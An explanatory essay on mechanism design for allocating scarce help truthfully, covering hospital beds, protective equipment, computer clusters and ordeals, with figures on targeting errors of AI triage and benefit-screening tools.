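# Truthful Claims of Need When AI Systems Allocate Help

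## What goes wrong when help depends on what people say they need?

Hospitals, benefit offices, food banks and emergency lines have less help to give than people ask for, and they decide who gets it partly by what people say about themselves. AI systems now take part in some of these decisions. The people asking know their own circumstances best, but they have a reason to overstate their need because they want the help. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies which rules make honesty the best choice in such cases.

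Suppose a hospital has one free bed and two patients. Each patient's need, measured by how much good the bed would do them, is equally likely to be 3 or 9. Each patient knows only their own number, and the hospital knows neither. The hospital announces that it will give the bed to whoever reports the higher number and toss a coin if they tie.

If both patients tell the truth, the rule works well. Whenever at least one patient has a need of 9, the bed goes to a patient with that need, and it does 7.5 units of good on average. But a patient with a need of 3 who expects the other to be honest has a reason to exaggerate. Saying 3 wins the bed only if the other patient also has a need of 3 and loses the coin toss, a chance of one in four. Saying 9 raises the chance to three in four. If the other patient exaggerates too, saying 3 never wins and saying 9 wins half the time. So both patients say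 9 whatever their need, the reports carry no information, and the hospital tosses a coin. The average good drops to 6. A patient who truthfully reports a need of 9 now gets the bed half the time, down from three times in four when everyone was honest.

The hospital in this example is the allocator, meaning the person, agency or AI system that decides who receives a scarce good or protection. The patients are claimants, meaning people, organisations or AI agents that report a need in order to receive something. Need is how much good the allocation would do by the allocator's standard, and only the claimant knows it in full. A report is whatever the claimant tells the allocator, true or false. The mechanism is the announced rule that turns reports into allocations and any checks or penalties. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) gives an equally broad definition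 from Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field: a system in which people send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. Some mechanisms include transfers, which are payments to or from claimants that depend on their reports.

### When the truth is the best report

A mechanism is incentive-compatible if no claimant gains by misreporting. Economists use two main forms of the term. In the dominant-strategy form, telling the truth is a claimant's best choice whatever the other claimants do. The Bayesian form requires only that telling the truth be best on average, given what the claimant expects the others to do. A lottery that ignores the reports trivially meets the dominant-strategy standard, because no lie can change the draw.

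Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), illustrates the difference between the two forms with a small bargaining problem. A seller values an object at $0 or $80 and a buyer values it at $20 or $100, all with equal chances. A mediator hears each of them in private and sets the terms. If the mediator splits the difference between the two reported values, a seller whose true value is $0 expects a profit of $30 from honesty and $45 from claiming $80. Myerson then changes the terms. A $0 seller and a $100 buyer still trade at $50. If only the seller's value is $0 or only the buyer's is $100, the trade goes through five times in six, at a price that gives that person a profit of $20. Honesty and lying now both bring the $0 seller $33.33 on average, so the mechanism is incentive-compatible in the Bayesian sense.

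Honesty is not a dominant strategy here, because a seller who found out that the buyer had reported $100 would expect $66.67 from lying and $50 from telling the truth. Bayesian honesty depends on what claimants know about one another, which is a weakness where applicants for the same housing or treatment share information. Keeping both sides honest here also means that they miss a trade that would have helped both one time in twelve.

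The revelation principle lets a designer rule out a better mechanism by checking only those in which people are asked for the truth and do best by telling it. Any result that some mechanism can produce when everyone follows their best strategy can also be produced by one of these truthful mechanisms. The proof starts with any mechanism and the strategies people would use in it, including lies. Suppose each person instead reports their need to a machine, which works out what someone with that need would have reported under the original mechanism and submits that report for them. Nobody gains by lying to the machine, because it already submits the report that serves them best. Myerson calls this "simulated lying".

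In the hospital bed example, the machine receives honest reports of 3 and 9, changes both to 9 and tosses a coin. Both patients have told the truth, but the sicker one is no better off. Truthful reports help only if the allocator can act on them without removing the reason to tell the truth. The principle is most useful for showing what is impossible. If no truthful mechanism gets the bed to the right patient, no other mechanism will. When two patients both want a single bed regardless of need, an allocator that relies on their claims alone cannot do better than a coin toss.

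The principle has limits. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes, a mechanism can have several equilibria (patterns of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing course alone), and people may settle into a bad one. Myerson also assumes a trustworthy mediator. Real allocators need commitment, the ability to follow an announced rule even when they would later prefer not to. The designer also has to know how need varies among claimants. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies an allocator that lacks this knowledge, hands out a good over many rounds and cannot charge for it. In that setting, no single mechanism that asks people for the truth works for every possible pattern of need. Old applications are a poor substitute for the missing knowledge because the applicants may have had reason to exaggerate.

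### Need, want and money

Payments can restore honesty. Suppose the hospital auctions the bed to the higher bidder but charges her the loser's bid. A patient who bids more than the bed is worth to her risks paying too much, while one who bids less risks losing it at a price she would have paid. Bidding the true value is best whatever the other patient does, so the auction is incentive-compatible in the dominant-strategy sense. It is the simplest of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms, in which each person's payment depends on what the others report.

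But bidders reveal their want, meaning how much they desire the good, and they express it in money. A patient with a need of 9 and only $400 cannot bid more than $400, while a well-off patient with a need of 3 may bid $5,000 for a night's reassurance. The well-off patient gets the bed, even though both bid honestly. Payments measure want and ability to pay, but the hospital was trying to measure need.

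What people want can also differ from what they need where no money changes hands. A frightened patient with a mild illness may be desperate for a bed, while a confused patient with a dangerous infection may insist on going home. Dai and colleagues list food banks, the matching of volunteers to tasks, and computing shared within a non-profit as places where charging is impractical or would defeat the organisation's purpose. But their allocator aims to maximise the private value claimants get from the good, which is the usual target in economics. An allocator of help has a harder job because it has to learn the facts that matter by its own standard from people who act on theirs.

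### How a report goes wrong

Suppose a council offers home care to people who cannot manage stairs and have nobody at home to help them. An applicant who climbs stairs every day but says she cannot is lying. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* gives the similar example of a well-insured worker who claims to be sick in order to do less work. An applicant who struggles on bad days but says he can never climb stairs is exaggerating a real difficulty. Another applicant may answer every question correctly but leave out that her adult son lives with her, which is omission. People also make honest mistakes when they misremember dates, misread forms or misjudge their own health, and on paper these mistakes look the same as lies.

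People can also understate their needs. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) lists several ways a patient's account can mislead an AI interviewer. Some patients describe a drug regimen that does not fit their condition, perhaps because they misremember it. Others describe their history selectively to support a diagnosis they already believe in, or conceal or play down suicidal thoughts. An allocator that discounts every report to allow for exaggeration would give patients who hide suicidal thoughts even lower priority.

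People can also qualify by changing their real condition, which makes their report true. In the council's scheme, the son moves out the week before the assessment. American heart transplants are a more serious case. Since 2018, the US rule has sorted patients into six tiers of urgency, based partly on the device that supports the patient's heart. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) describes a "device game". The rule gives patients with a durable implanted pump a lower priority than they had before, so a hospital has a reason to choose a different device, even one that suits the patient less well.

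The paper treats this as a costly form of misreporting, but the two are better kept separate, because an inspector who visited the ward would find the device that the form describes. Myerson similarly distinguishes adverse selection, the problem of getting people to share what they know, from moral hazard, the problem of actions that others cannot easily monitor. Inspection can expose a false statement, but it does little when someone has arranged the facts to make the statement true. In that case, the allocator has to reconsider which facts should earn priority.

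### Inclusion and exclusion errors

An allocator can make two kinds of error. An inclusion error is help given to someone who does not qualify, and an exclusion error is help withheld from someone who does. The World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations food agency, teaches its offices to calculate both. In one example from WFP's *Methodological Note on Targeting Errors Measurement* (2025), 70 people in a group of 100 are vulnerable. The criteria select 40 of them, along with 10 people who are not vulnerable. The inclusion error is 10 out of the 50 people selected, or 20%. The exclusion error is 30 out of the 70 vulnerable people, or 43%.

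Those figures are better than chance, but not by much. A lottery for the same 50 places would on average select 15 people who are not vulnerable and miss 35 who are, for errors of 30% and 50%. WFP tells its offices never to tolerate an error of 50% or more, reasoning that this would equal random selection. That ceiling is too high where most people are in need, because a lottery's inclusion error would already be well below it.

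The World Bank's 2022 book *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* points out that when an anti-poverty programme has a fixed budget, each person included by mistake uses up money that could have helped someone in the target group, so fewer inclusion errors mean fewer exclusion errors. Changing how readily the allocator approves claims, however, reduces one error by increasing the other. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) models that trade-off for AI-assisted triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Per 10,000 emergency department visits, it projects 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false alarms, or roughly three or four extra false alarms for each additional critical patient found. These figures are projections from assumed thresholds, not observed outcomes.

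Some people qualify for help but get nothing because the money ran out. WFP calls them "excluded by design" and leaves them out of its error rates, though it wants offices to report their number separately. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* counts exclusion more broadly, noting that a poor person shut out by mistake ends up in the same position as one whom a small programme never reached. Publishing the broader count seems more honest, since an agency can have a low error rate and still leave most of the need unmet.

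Neither kind of error proves that anyone misreported. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* points out that a family that loses its income a few days before a survey will look wrongly excluded, even if it has not yet applied for help. A household that starts earning from a small poultry business while the rules still entitle it to payments will look wrongly included.

### AI systems that sort people by what they report

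In July 2026 England's health service announced a wider rollout of an AI triage tool in its patient app. The tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers, according to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*. It then directs the patient to a family doctor, a pharmacy, an emergency department, a community service or self-care, or it passes the answers to clinicians who set the priorities. NHS England plans to reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and all users of the app by April 2028. A trial at a practice in Sussex cut the number of people queuing on the phone by 29%, but this does not show that the right patients got the appointments. The figure had not yet appeared in any independent publication when Stan (2026) covered the announcement in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul*.

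American 911 centres are moving the same way, with 42% using, piloting or evaluating AI, according to Carey (2026) in *Survey*. KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line* reports that Utah's Salt Lake Valley centre scheduled an AI assistant to start answering routine non-emergency calls on December 4, 2026, while trained dispatchers continue to answer 911 calls. This gives callers who would rather talk to a person a small incentive to exaggerate, for example by describing a noisy party as a fight.

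Few agencies publish error rates for such tools. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does for an older and simpler one, which scans about 2 million messages a month from people on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The tool uses only the words in each message to flag those that may indicate a risk of harm. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* gives a precision of 15.3% for 2024, meaning that about 85% of flagged messages were not urgent (inclusion errors), and a recall of 79.7%, meaning that the tool missed about 20% of urgent messages.

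The true miss rate may well be higher. The tool learned from messages that staff had flagged by hand, but staff had looked only at messages containing particular keywords, so an urgent message in unusual language could count as non-urgent in the data. Caseworkers still read every message, which limits the harm, but the ones the tool misses wait longer.

AI systems can make both errors even when nobody has misreported anything. In a test cited by *CARE-Bench* (2026), ChatGPT Health, a consumer health chatbot, assessed written case descriptions. It underrated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overrated that of 64.8% of cases suitable for care at home. Tests of language models as allocators often give claimants no way to misreport either. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave their models each recipient's measured results, so no recipient could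 exaggerate.

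## Can claims be made truthful with no checks and no payments?

An allocator that cannot inspect claims or charge for help can still choose how reports determine who gets help. In the hardest case, everyone wants the same indivisible good and cares only about the chance of getting it. Under an incentive-compatible rule, a claimant's report then cannot affect that claimant's own chance.

The hospital bed example shows why. With the other patient's report held fixed, let p(3) be a patient's chance of getting the bed if they report a need of 3, and p(9) their chance if they report 9. If p(9) is higher, a patient whose need is 3 does better by reporting 9, and if p(3) is higher, a patient whose need is 9 does better by reporting 3. Honesty is best for both only if the two chances are equal, and the same argument applies to any other pair of reports. How badly a patient wants the bed makes no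 difference, because anyone who would gain from it, whether a little or a lot, prefers the higher chance.

The argument also holds for Bayesian incentive compatibility, a weaker condition, if p is a patient's chance of getting the bed averaged over the other patient's possible reports. When that chance does not vary with her need, her average benefit from the bed is the chance times 6, the average need. The two patients' chances add up to at most 1, so if their needs are independent, no truthful rule does more good on average than the coin toss.

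Computer scientists met the same problem when they let people set the priority of their own jobs. *Tycoon*, a paper on sharing computers through a market, simulated 100 users who submitted tasks with deadlines to ten machines. Strategic users who could set priorities freely gave every task top priority. This did little harm while the machines were moderately busy, but the tasks produced no value once the machines were saturated. Users with a limited budget to spend on priority had to show which tasks mattered to them.

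Without a budget, claims can carry information only if people with different needs want different things from the allocator. That can happen when a claimant can have too much of a good, or when there are several goods to choose from.

### Supplies a claimant can have too much of

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the American nonprofit GetUsPPE received more than 7,000 requests for masks, gowns and other protective equipment within three weeks and allocated supplies based on what health facilities said they needed. Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani (2026) use this case to motivate *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands*. They also cite the US Government Accountability Office, which reported concerns that states may have requested more than they needed. But a hospital does not want unlimited gowns, since it has to store the surplus and may throw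 it away.

Suppose two hospitals need 40 and 80 boxes of gowns and the allocator has 100. Proportional rationing, which gives each hospital the same fraction of its claim, gives them 33.3 and 66.7 boxes. The first hospital can get its full 40 by claiming 53.3, which is 40% of the new total of 133.3. The second hospital then has a reason to claim 213, which would get it 80. The first can respond by claiming 142, the second by claiming 569, and the claims keep growing without limit. If the allocator refuses any claim above 300, the second hospital claims 300 and receives 60, while the first claims 200 and receives 40.

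When claims are honest, the uniform rule produces the same division. It gives each claimant the smaller of its claim and a common ceiling, which is set so that the supply just runs out. Here the ceiling is 60, so the hospitals receive 40 and 60. The first hospital gets exactly what it wants. The second would like more, but any claim below 60 brings it less, and any claim above 60 still brings it 60, because a hospital cannot raise the ceiling by asking for more.

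*The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences* (Sprumont, 1991) studied how a group can divide a fixed amount of work when each member has an ideal amount and is less satisfied the further the assignment lies from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. *Sprumont's characterization of the uniform rule when all single-peaked preferences are admissible* (Weymark, 1999) restates the theorem that only the uniform rule is efficient, anonymous and incentive-compatible in the dominant-strategy sense. Efficient means that no other division would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. Anonymous means that swapping members' names only swaps their amounts. Incentive-compatible in the dominant-strategy sense means that no member can do better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report.

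The uniform rule meets a smaller share of larger needs. Proportional rationing of honest claims would cover 83% of each hospital's need, while the uniform rule covers all of the first hospital's and 75% of the second's. An allocator meant to equalize coverage will therefore have a reason to switch to 33.3 and 66.7 boxes once it has received honest claims. Hospitals that expect the switch will exaggerate from the start, so the rule works only if the allocator can commit to keeping it. The original problem also returns above the ceiling, since a hospital that needs 80 boxes and one that needs 800 both receive 60.

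Truthfulness also depends on claimants having a point beyond which they want no more. A hospital that can store spare gowns for free neither gains nor loses by overclaiming, so it has no firm reason to be honest. A hospital that can sell them always wants more, so a rule can remove its incentive to lie only by giving it the same amount whatever it claims. The uniform rule therefore suits perishable food or bulky equipment better than cash.

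### Claimants who arrive one at a time

The uniform rule needs all the claims at once. Salamat and colleagues study an allocator that visits claimants in turn and cannot take anything back. At each visit it announces a rule, hears a claim, hands over an amount and moves on with what is left. It knows how needs are distributed but not the need of any particular claimant. A claimant with need d who receives x gets a benefit of

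min(x, d) − α × max(x − d, 0),

where α is the cost to the claimant of each unit beyond its need.

Salamat and colleagues prove that every incentive-compatible rule without randomness is equivalent to a menu, in which the allocator fixes a set of attainable amounts and each claimant receives its favourite. A claimant can get any amount the rule ever gives out by changing its report, so honesty is best only if the honest report leads to the claimant's favourite amount. Conversely, if claimants always receive their favourite amount, they can't gain by lying.

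The menu may have gaps. Suppose that a clinic can have any amount up to 20 crates, or exactly 60, but nothing in between. A clinic that needs 35 has to choose between too little and too much. Taking 20 is worth 20 to it. Taking 60 is worth 35 minus α times the 25 spare crates. For a gap between a lower amount v and an upper amount u, the clinic switches from one to the other when its need reaches the jump point

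τ = (v + αu) / (1 + α).

If a spare crate does a clinic as much harm as a needed one does good (α = 1), the jump point is 40, so the clinic that needs 35 takes 20. At α = 3, the jump point rises to 50 because clinics are more wary of a surplus.

The simplest menu offers every amount from zero up to a cap, so claimants get what they ask for up to that cap. Suppose the allocator with 100 boxes sets a cap of 50 for whichever hospital it visits first and lets the second have what it needs from the rest. If it visits the smaller hospital first, the two receive 40 and 60, as under the uniform rule. If it visits the larger first, that hospital receives 50 and the smaller 40, and 10 boxes are left over because the allocator had to set the cap before it knew who was next.

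Salamat and colleagues judge rules by the fill rate, the fraction of a claimant's need that the allocation meets. At each visit, the score is the lower of the current fill rate and the fill rate the allocator can expect to achieve later, averaged over possible needs. A cap is always optimal for the last claimant. With two claimants, a cap is also optimal for the first if α is below a threshold that depends on how needs are distributed. Where larger needs are at least as common as smaller ones, the threshold is 1, so a cap is optimal as long as a spare unit harms the claimant no more than a needed unit helps. Where small needs are more common, the threshold is lower, so a cap is guaranteed to be optimal in fewer cases.

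A gap gives claimants just above the jump point more than they need, which wastes stock, and those just below it less than they need, which saves some for later. When α is small, the jump point is near the bottom of the gap and most claimants in the gap receive too much, so the allocator does better by filling it. When α is large, most of them receive too little, and the stock saved can make the gap worth keeping.

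In one numerical example with α = 10, the allocator has 0.45 units and expects the second claimant to need a lot. The best cap is about 0.169 and scores about 0.35. A menu that offers anything up to 0.071, or exactly 0.176, scores about 0.37. That menu gives 0.071 to a claimant who needs 0.16 and 0.176 to one who needs 0.17. A cap is much easier to explain, and few agencies could defend such a difference in awards for a gain of 0.02.

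The proof that caps are optimal does not carry over directly to longer queues. For those, Salamat and colleagues restricted the amounts to a grid and computed the best menu, with an error that shrinks as the grid gets finer. They then simulated three claimants in 1,440 scenarios to measure how much an allocator loses to strategic claims if it uses the rule that would be best if everyone were honest. The allocator lost an average of 36.4% when supplies came to 40% of expected need, and 34.0% when they came to 60%. The loss was smaller when supplies were very scarce, because the rule then limited even the largest claims, and when supplies were plentiful, because claimants then had little to gain from lying.

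Switching to the best incentive-compatible rule recovered part of the loss. When a surplus harmed claimants only slightly (α = 0.1), the average gain was 12.0% where needs varied least and 7.9% where they varied most. These figures probably overstate what a real agency would gain, since every simulated claimant lied whenever lying helped them, and the allocator knew both α and the true distribution of needs. Salamat and colleagues suggest studying a mixture of honest and strategic claimants in future work.

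### Choosing between different goods

A claimant who always wants more can still reveal something about their needs if asking for one good means giving up another. Suppose a council has two flats for two households, one on the ground floor and one next to a dialysis clinic. Each household would get 9 units of benefit from the flat that suits it and 3 from the other, and each flat is equally likely to be the one that suits it. If the council ignores what the households say, the two households get an average of 12 units in total.

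Now the council asks each household to name a flat. If they name different flats, each gets its choice. If they name the same one, the council tosses a coin and gives the loser the other. Each household does best by naming the flat that suits it, whatever the other does. It is certain to get that flat if the other household names a different one, and has a half chance if both name the same one. The households want different flats half the time, and then they get 18 units between them. Otherwise they get 12, so the average rises to 15.

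One food bank may be short of fresh vegetables and another of baby formula. Salamat and colleagues credit a 2022 study by Canice Prendergast with showing how valuable knowledge of these local needs is in allocating food.

But the households reveal only which flat suits them better, not how much they need a flat. Suppose one household would get 30 units of benefit from the ground-floor flat and 10 from the other flat, while the second household would get 9 and 3. Both name the ground-floor flat, and the council tosses a coin. If there is only one flat and both households want it, the impossibility proof applies again.

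### Sharing computers

Users of a computer cluster (many machines that run jobs for many people) compete for several resources, chiefly processors and memory. A task needs these in fixed proportions, so extra memory is useless without more processors. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) uses this fact to design a sharing rule that gives users no reason to lie about what their tasks need.

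A user's dominant resource is the one they hold the largest fraction of, relative to the total supply, and that fraction is their dominant share. Whenever there is room, the scheduler starts a task for the user with the smallest dominant share. In the standard example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Each of Ann's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 11% of the processors and 22% of the memory, so her dominant resource is memory. Each of Ben's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, so his dominant resource is processors.

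| Task started | Ann's dominant share | Ben's dominant share | Processors left | Memory left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 22% | 0% | 8 | 14 GB |
| Ben | 22% | 33% | 5 | 13 GB |
| Ann | 44% | 33% | 4 | 9 GB |
| Ben | 44% | 67% | 1 | 8 GB |
| Ann | 67% | 67% | 0 | 4 GB |

*Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* (Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) gives a formula for the final share. It measures each user's needs as fractions of the total supply of each resource and divides them by that user's largest fraction. It then adds the results for each resource and divides 1 by the larger sum. Ann's needs become 1/2 for processors and 1 for memory, and Ben's become 1 and 1/6. The sums are 3/2 for processors and 7/6 for memory, so the final share is 1 divided by 3/2, or 2/3.

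The formula also shows how lying would leave Ann worse off. If she claims 2 processors per task, her adjusted needs become 1 and 1, the sum for processors rises to 2, and everyone's dominant share falls to 1/2. She then gets 9 GB, enough for 2.25 tasks if tasks can be split, instead of the 3 she could run by claiming honestly, and her extra processors stand idle. Doubling both of her figures would change nothing, because the formula uses only their proportions.

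Other sensible rules fail this test. One gives each user an equal share of everything and lets them trade at market prices. The conference slides *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, by Ghodsi and his co-authors, apply this rule to the same cluster. Ben gets 55% of the processors if he is honest and 60% if he claims to need 2 GB per task, and the extra processors let him run more tasks. So a trade-off between goods does not by itself guarantee honest claims. A scheduler that tries to keep the whole cluster busy is also easy to exploit, because a user who claims more processors than her tasks need seems to be using processors that would otherwise sit idle.

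The slides also describe two cases from industry. A cloud provider set separate quotas for map and reduce, the two stages of a common kind of data-processing job. Some users found the map quota low, so they ran their map work in slots meant for reduce. A search company offered dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example 80% of the time, and users wrote loops that only kept the processor busy. This second trick resembles the "device game" in heart transplants, since the machines really were busy. The slides don't identify either company or indicate how common the tricks were.

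Parkes and colleagues later strengthened the original result by proving that users cannot profit from false claims even if they coordinate them. But they also showed that with m resources the rule can deliver as little as about 1/m of the total benefit of the best allocation, and that every incentive-compatible rule has the same weakness. If tasks cannot be split, no incentive-compatible rule can be efficient and also leave every user at least as well off as an equal split would. Their own rule for such tasks keeps those last two properties but does not guarantee honesty.

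Real clusters also consist of separate machines. In *Dominant Resource Fairness in Cloud Computing Systems with Heterogeneous Servers*, Wang, Li and Liang (2014) divide the 9 processors and 18 GB between one machine with 1 processor and 14 GB and another with 8 processors and 4 GB. Ann can then run only two tasks instead of the three the rule assigns her. Wang, Li and Liang extend the rule to unequal machines and prove that users still cannot gain by lying.

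Truthful claims are harder to secure when needs change over time and the scheduler tries to even out what people have received so far. Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos (2021), in *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands*, show that a user may then gain by understating their needs. Taking less today strengthens the user's claim tomorrow and weakens the claims of rivals who received the resources the user gave up. With a single resource, a lie can raise a user's total benefit by at most half, and overstating never helps. With several resources, the possible gain is larger, but a user has to know everyone's future needs to be sure of any gain.

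Metin (2025), in *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness*, reports a way for users to get more resources from the original rule by inflating their demands, and proposes a variant that favours small requests. This need not contradict the earlier proofs, which concern how many tasks a user can run and assume that tasks can be split. A user may hold more of a cluster without running more tasks. Bonald and Roberts (2014), in *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance*, argue that the guarantee of honesty is unimportant in practice when jobs come and go at random, and that another sharing rule, proportional fairness, performs better.

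*A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025) calls cluster users "notorious" for overestimating what their tasks need, which leads schedulers to set aside more than the tasks use. Many of these overestimates are probably honest mistakes, because users rarely know exactly what a job will consume when they submit it, as *Flex* (2020) points out. An incentive-compatible rule cannot correct a wrong figure that the claimant believes. Ghodsi and his co-authors suggest measuring what jobs consume, which would catch the mistakes but not the loops at the search company.

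## Does making people work for help reveal who needs it?

When everyone wants the same good, claims alone reveal nothing, because rating one's need at 9 is as easy as rating it at 3. A claim that takes effort can reveal more. Economists use the word ordeal for a burden, such as queuing or paperwork, that claimants must bear to receive help. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, argued that ordeals can direct help to the right people when the allocator cannot observe need. In their example, a payment would bring one person 100 units of wellbeing and another only 10. If applying reduces wellbeing by 11 units, the first person still gains 89 by applying, while the second would lose 1 and so does not apply.

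### When a burden sorts people correctly

The argument for making people work for help has three premises. The first is that claimants know how much the help is worth to them and how great the burden will be, and apply only if the help outweighs the burden. The second is that the burden is smaller for the needy, relative to what they gain, than for everyone else. The third is that the improvement in targeting is worth more than the effort people waste.

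Suppose a food parcel is worth 9 to Maria, whose cupboard is empty, and 3 to Tom, whose cupboard is full. Maria loses 2 for each hour she queues, and Tom loses 3 because he gives up better-paid work. Maria will queue for up to four and a half hours and Tom for up to one, so only Maria, who needs the parcel more, will join a two-hour queue.

Suppose Maria has a bad back and an hour of standing costs her 12. She will queue for at most 45 minutes, so any queue long enough to deter Tom also deters her. Paperwork can fail in the same way. A form that takes Tom half an hour costs him 1.5, so he applies. Suppose Maria's back is fine but she reads poorly, and the form takes her five hours. It costs her 10, so she gives up a parcel worth 9.

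Later economists found these failures within the original theory. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, show that the same model can give the opposite result when the burden is mental effort instead of time. Even a burden of time may not reveal who needs help, because losing an hour costs the rich more money but may reduce the wellbeing of the poor more, as Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*.

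A well-chosen burden can leave even the people who bear it better off. In another of Nichols and Zeckhauser's examples, a government limits how much a low earner may earn while receiving support. The limit hurts her, but it hurts a high earner posing as a low earner much more, so the government can raise the payment from 1.25 to 1.575 without attracting impostors. This leaves the low earner better off than she would be without the limit.

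Nichols and Zeckhauser also defended paying for some treatment only in hospital, since most seriously ill patients would want to be there anyway. But they described a girl with viral encephalitis who preferred to be at home and could get coverage only in hospital, until President Reagan had the rule waived for her. They conceded that any workable restriction will admit some impostors and turn away some people it should help.

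### The cost of wasted effort

Unlike a payment, which benefits whoever receives it, an hour in a queue benefits nobody. Economists call such waste "money burning." Hartline and Roughgarden (2008), in *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning*, judge a rule by the total value of the good to those who get it, minus the burdens everyone bears.

In the hospital bed example, suppose anyone who reports a need of 9 must bear a burden of 1.5 units. A patient with a need of 3 who reports it honestly has a one-in-four chance of a bed worth 3 units, for an expected benefit of 0.75. Exaggerating raises the chance to three in four and the expected benefit to 2.25, but the burden brings that back down to 0.75, so honesty is now as good as lying. The bed then does 7.5 units of good on average instead of 6. But each patient bears the burden half the time, which wastes an average of 1.5 units between them.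 The net benefit is therefore 6 units, the same as from a coin toss with no burden.

If the burden were only half as hard on a patient with a need of 9 as on an impostor, the waste would fall to 0.75 and the ordeal would do better than the coin toss. If it is equally hard on everyone, the result depends on how unequal the needs are. Hartline and Roughgarden show that with two claimants, a lottery does better unless one values the good at least three times as much as the other. Needs of 9 and 3 are right at that threshold.

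Burdens work best when a few people need far more than the rest. Suppose nine patients in ten have a need of 1 and one in ten has a need of 100. If two patients are chosen at random, helping one by coin toss does 10.9 units of good on average. A burden of 0.5 on anyone who reports 100 is enough to stop the others from exaggerating, and it raises the average to 19.7 after subtracting the burden. But if needs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, making patients compete through effort yields 3.3 units after subtracting the effort, compared with 5 for a coin toss.

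The general rule depends on the hazard rate, which is the number of claimants with a given level of need relative to the number with at least that much. Hartline and Roughgarden prove that if this rate never falls as need rises, a plain lottery is optimal. If it falls throughout, the allocator should serve the claimants who report the greatest need and impose burdens that keep claimants honest. If the rate rises in some ranges and falls in others, the best rule can use burdens to sort claimants into bands and hold a lottery within a band.

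### Claimants who can inflate their evidence

Hartline and Roughgarden's burdens reveal how much people want a good, which may differ from how much they need it. Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, study claimants who all want the item equally but differ in how much they deserve it. Each claimant has a true score θ and presents evidence showing a score of s. Evidence at or below the true score is free, and each unit of inflation costs η. If the item is worth 1 and the claimant gets it with probability x, the claimant's payoff is

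x − η × max(s − θ, 0).

The evidence can still identify more deserving claimants, because they need to inflate it less to reach a high score. The allocator puts chosen weights on how deserving the recipients are and how well off the claimants are after the effort of inflating their evidence.

Claimants stay honest as long as each extra unit of score raises their chance of getting the item by no more than η. In one of Li and Qiu's examples, two claimants compete for one item, η is 1, and a claimant with true score θ has a θ² chance of outscoring the other if both are honest. A claimant with a score of 0.6 would therefore win 36% of the time. Passing as 0.7 would raise that to 49%, a gain worth 0.13 of the item's value for effort worth 0.1, so she inflates. Claimants above her then have to inflate to stay ahead. Li and Qiu's formulas imply that a claimant with the top score of 1 presents a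 score of 1.25, wasting a quarter of the item's value to keep a place she would have had if nobody inflated.

Randomising helps because it reduces the reward for a higher score. In the best rule for this example, when both claimants fall in a middle band, the one with the higher score is more likely to get the item but not certain to. Nobody in the band then gains by inflating their score, and claimants above it need to inflate less to stay ahead. Li and Qiu prove that where strict ranking would tempt people to inflate, the optimal rule either removes the temptation completely or keeps the ranking and accepts the waste.

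The best place to randomise depends on how scarce the item is. When many claimants compete for a single item, most have so little chance that inflating their scores is pointless, and the best rule comes close to giving the item to the highest score. But the few at the top would put great effort into outdoing rivals who are almost equally deserving. Drawing lots among them avoids much of that effort and still gives the item to someone almost as deserving as the top claimant. This advantage does not disappear as the number of claimants grows.

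When there is only enough help for a fixed share of claimants, as in many housing and food programmes, those near the cut-off are most tempted to exaggerate, because a small exaggeration can decide the outcome. The allocator should draw lots among these claimants, serve those well above the cut-off and refuse those well below it. All this assumes that exaggerating is equally hard for every claimant. Li and Qiu leave open whether randomising is still best when some people are better at misrepresenting their need than others, as a family with a good lawyer might be.

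### What happened when burdens changed

Indonesia's conditional cash transfer programme pays very poor families an average of about $130 a year for up to six years. In *Self-Targeting*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2016) randomly divided 400 villages between two ways of enrolling families. In some villages, officials listed households likely to qualify, interviewed them at home and enrolled those who passed an asset test. In the others, households had to travel to a registration site and wait to take the same test, which cost them an average of about $1.70 in time and money.

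In villages that required people to apply, recipients consumed 21% less per person than recipients elsewhere. The very poorest households in those villages were also twice as likely to receive the money as those elsewhere, although only about 60% of the very poor applied. When Alatas and colleagues placed some registration sites farther away, fewer people applied, but the poor did not make up a larger share of applicants.

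Alatas and colleagues estimate that the small burden kept better-off households away mainly because they expected to fail the asset test that followed. A household with median consumption had only a 3.6% chance of getting the money if it applied. Without the test, a cost of $1.70 would hardly deter anyone from seeking $130 a year.

Deshpande and Li studied the closing of 118 US Social Security offices, which help people apply for disability benefits but do not make the medical decisions. They compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later. Applications fell by 10%, but the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%. The closings therefore deterred many people who would have qualified, especially people with little education and moderately severe conditions.

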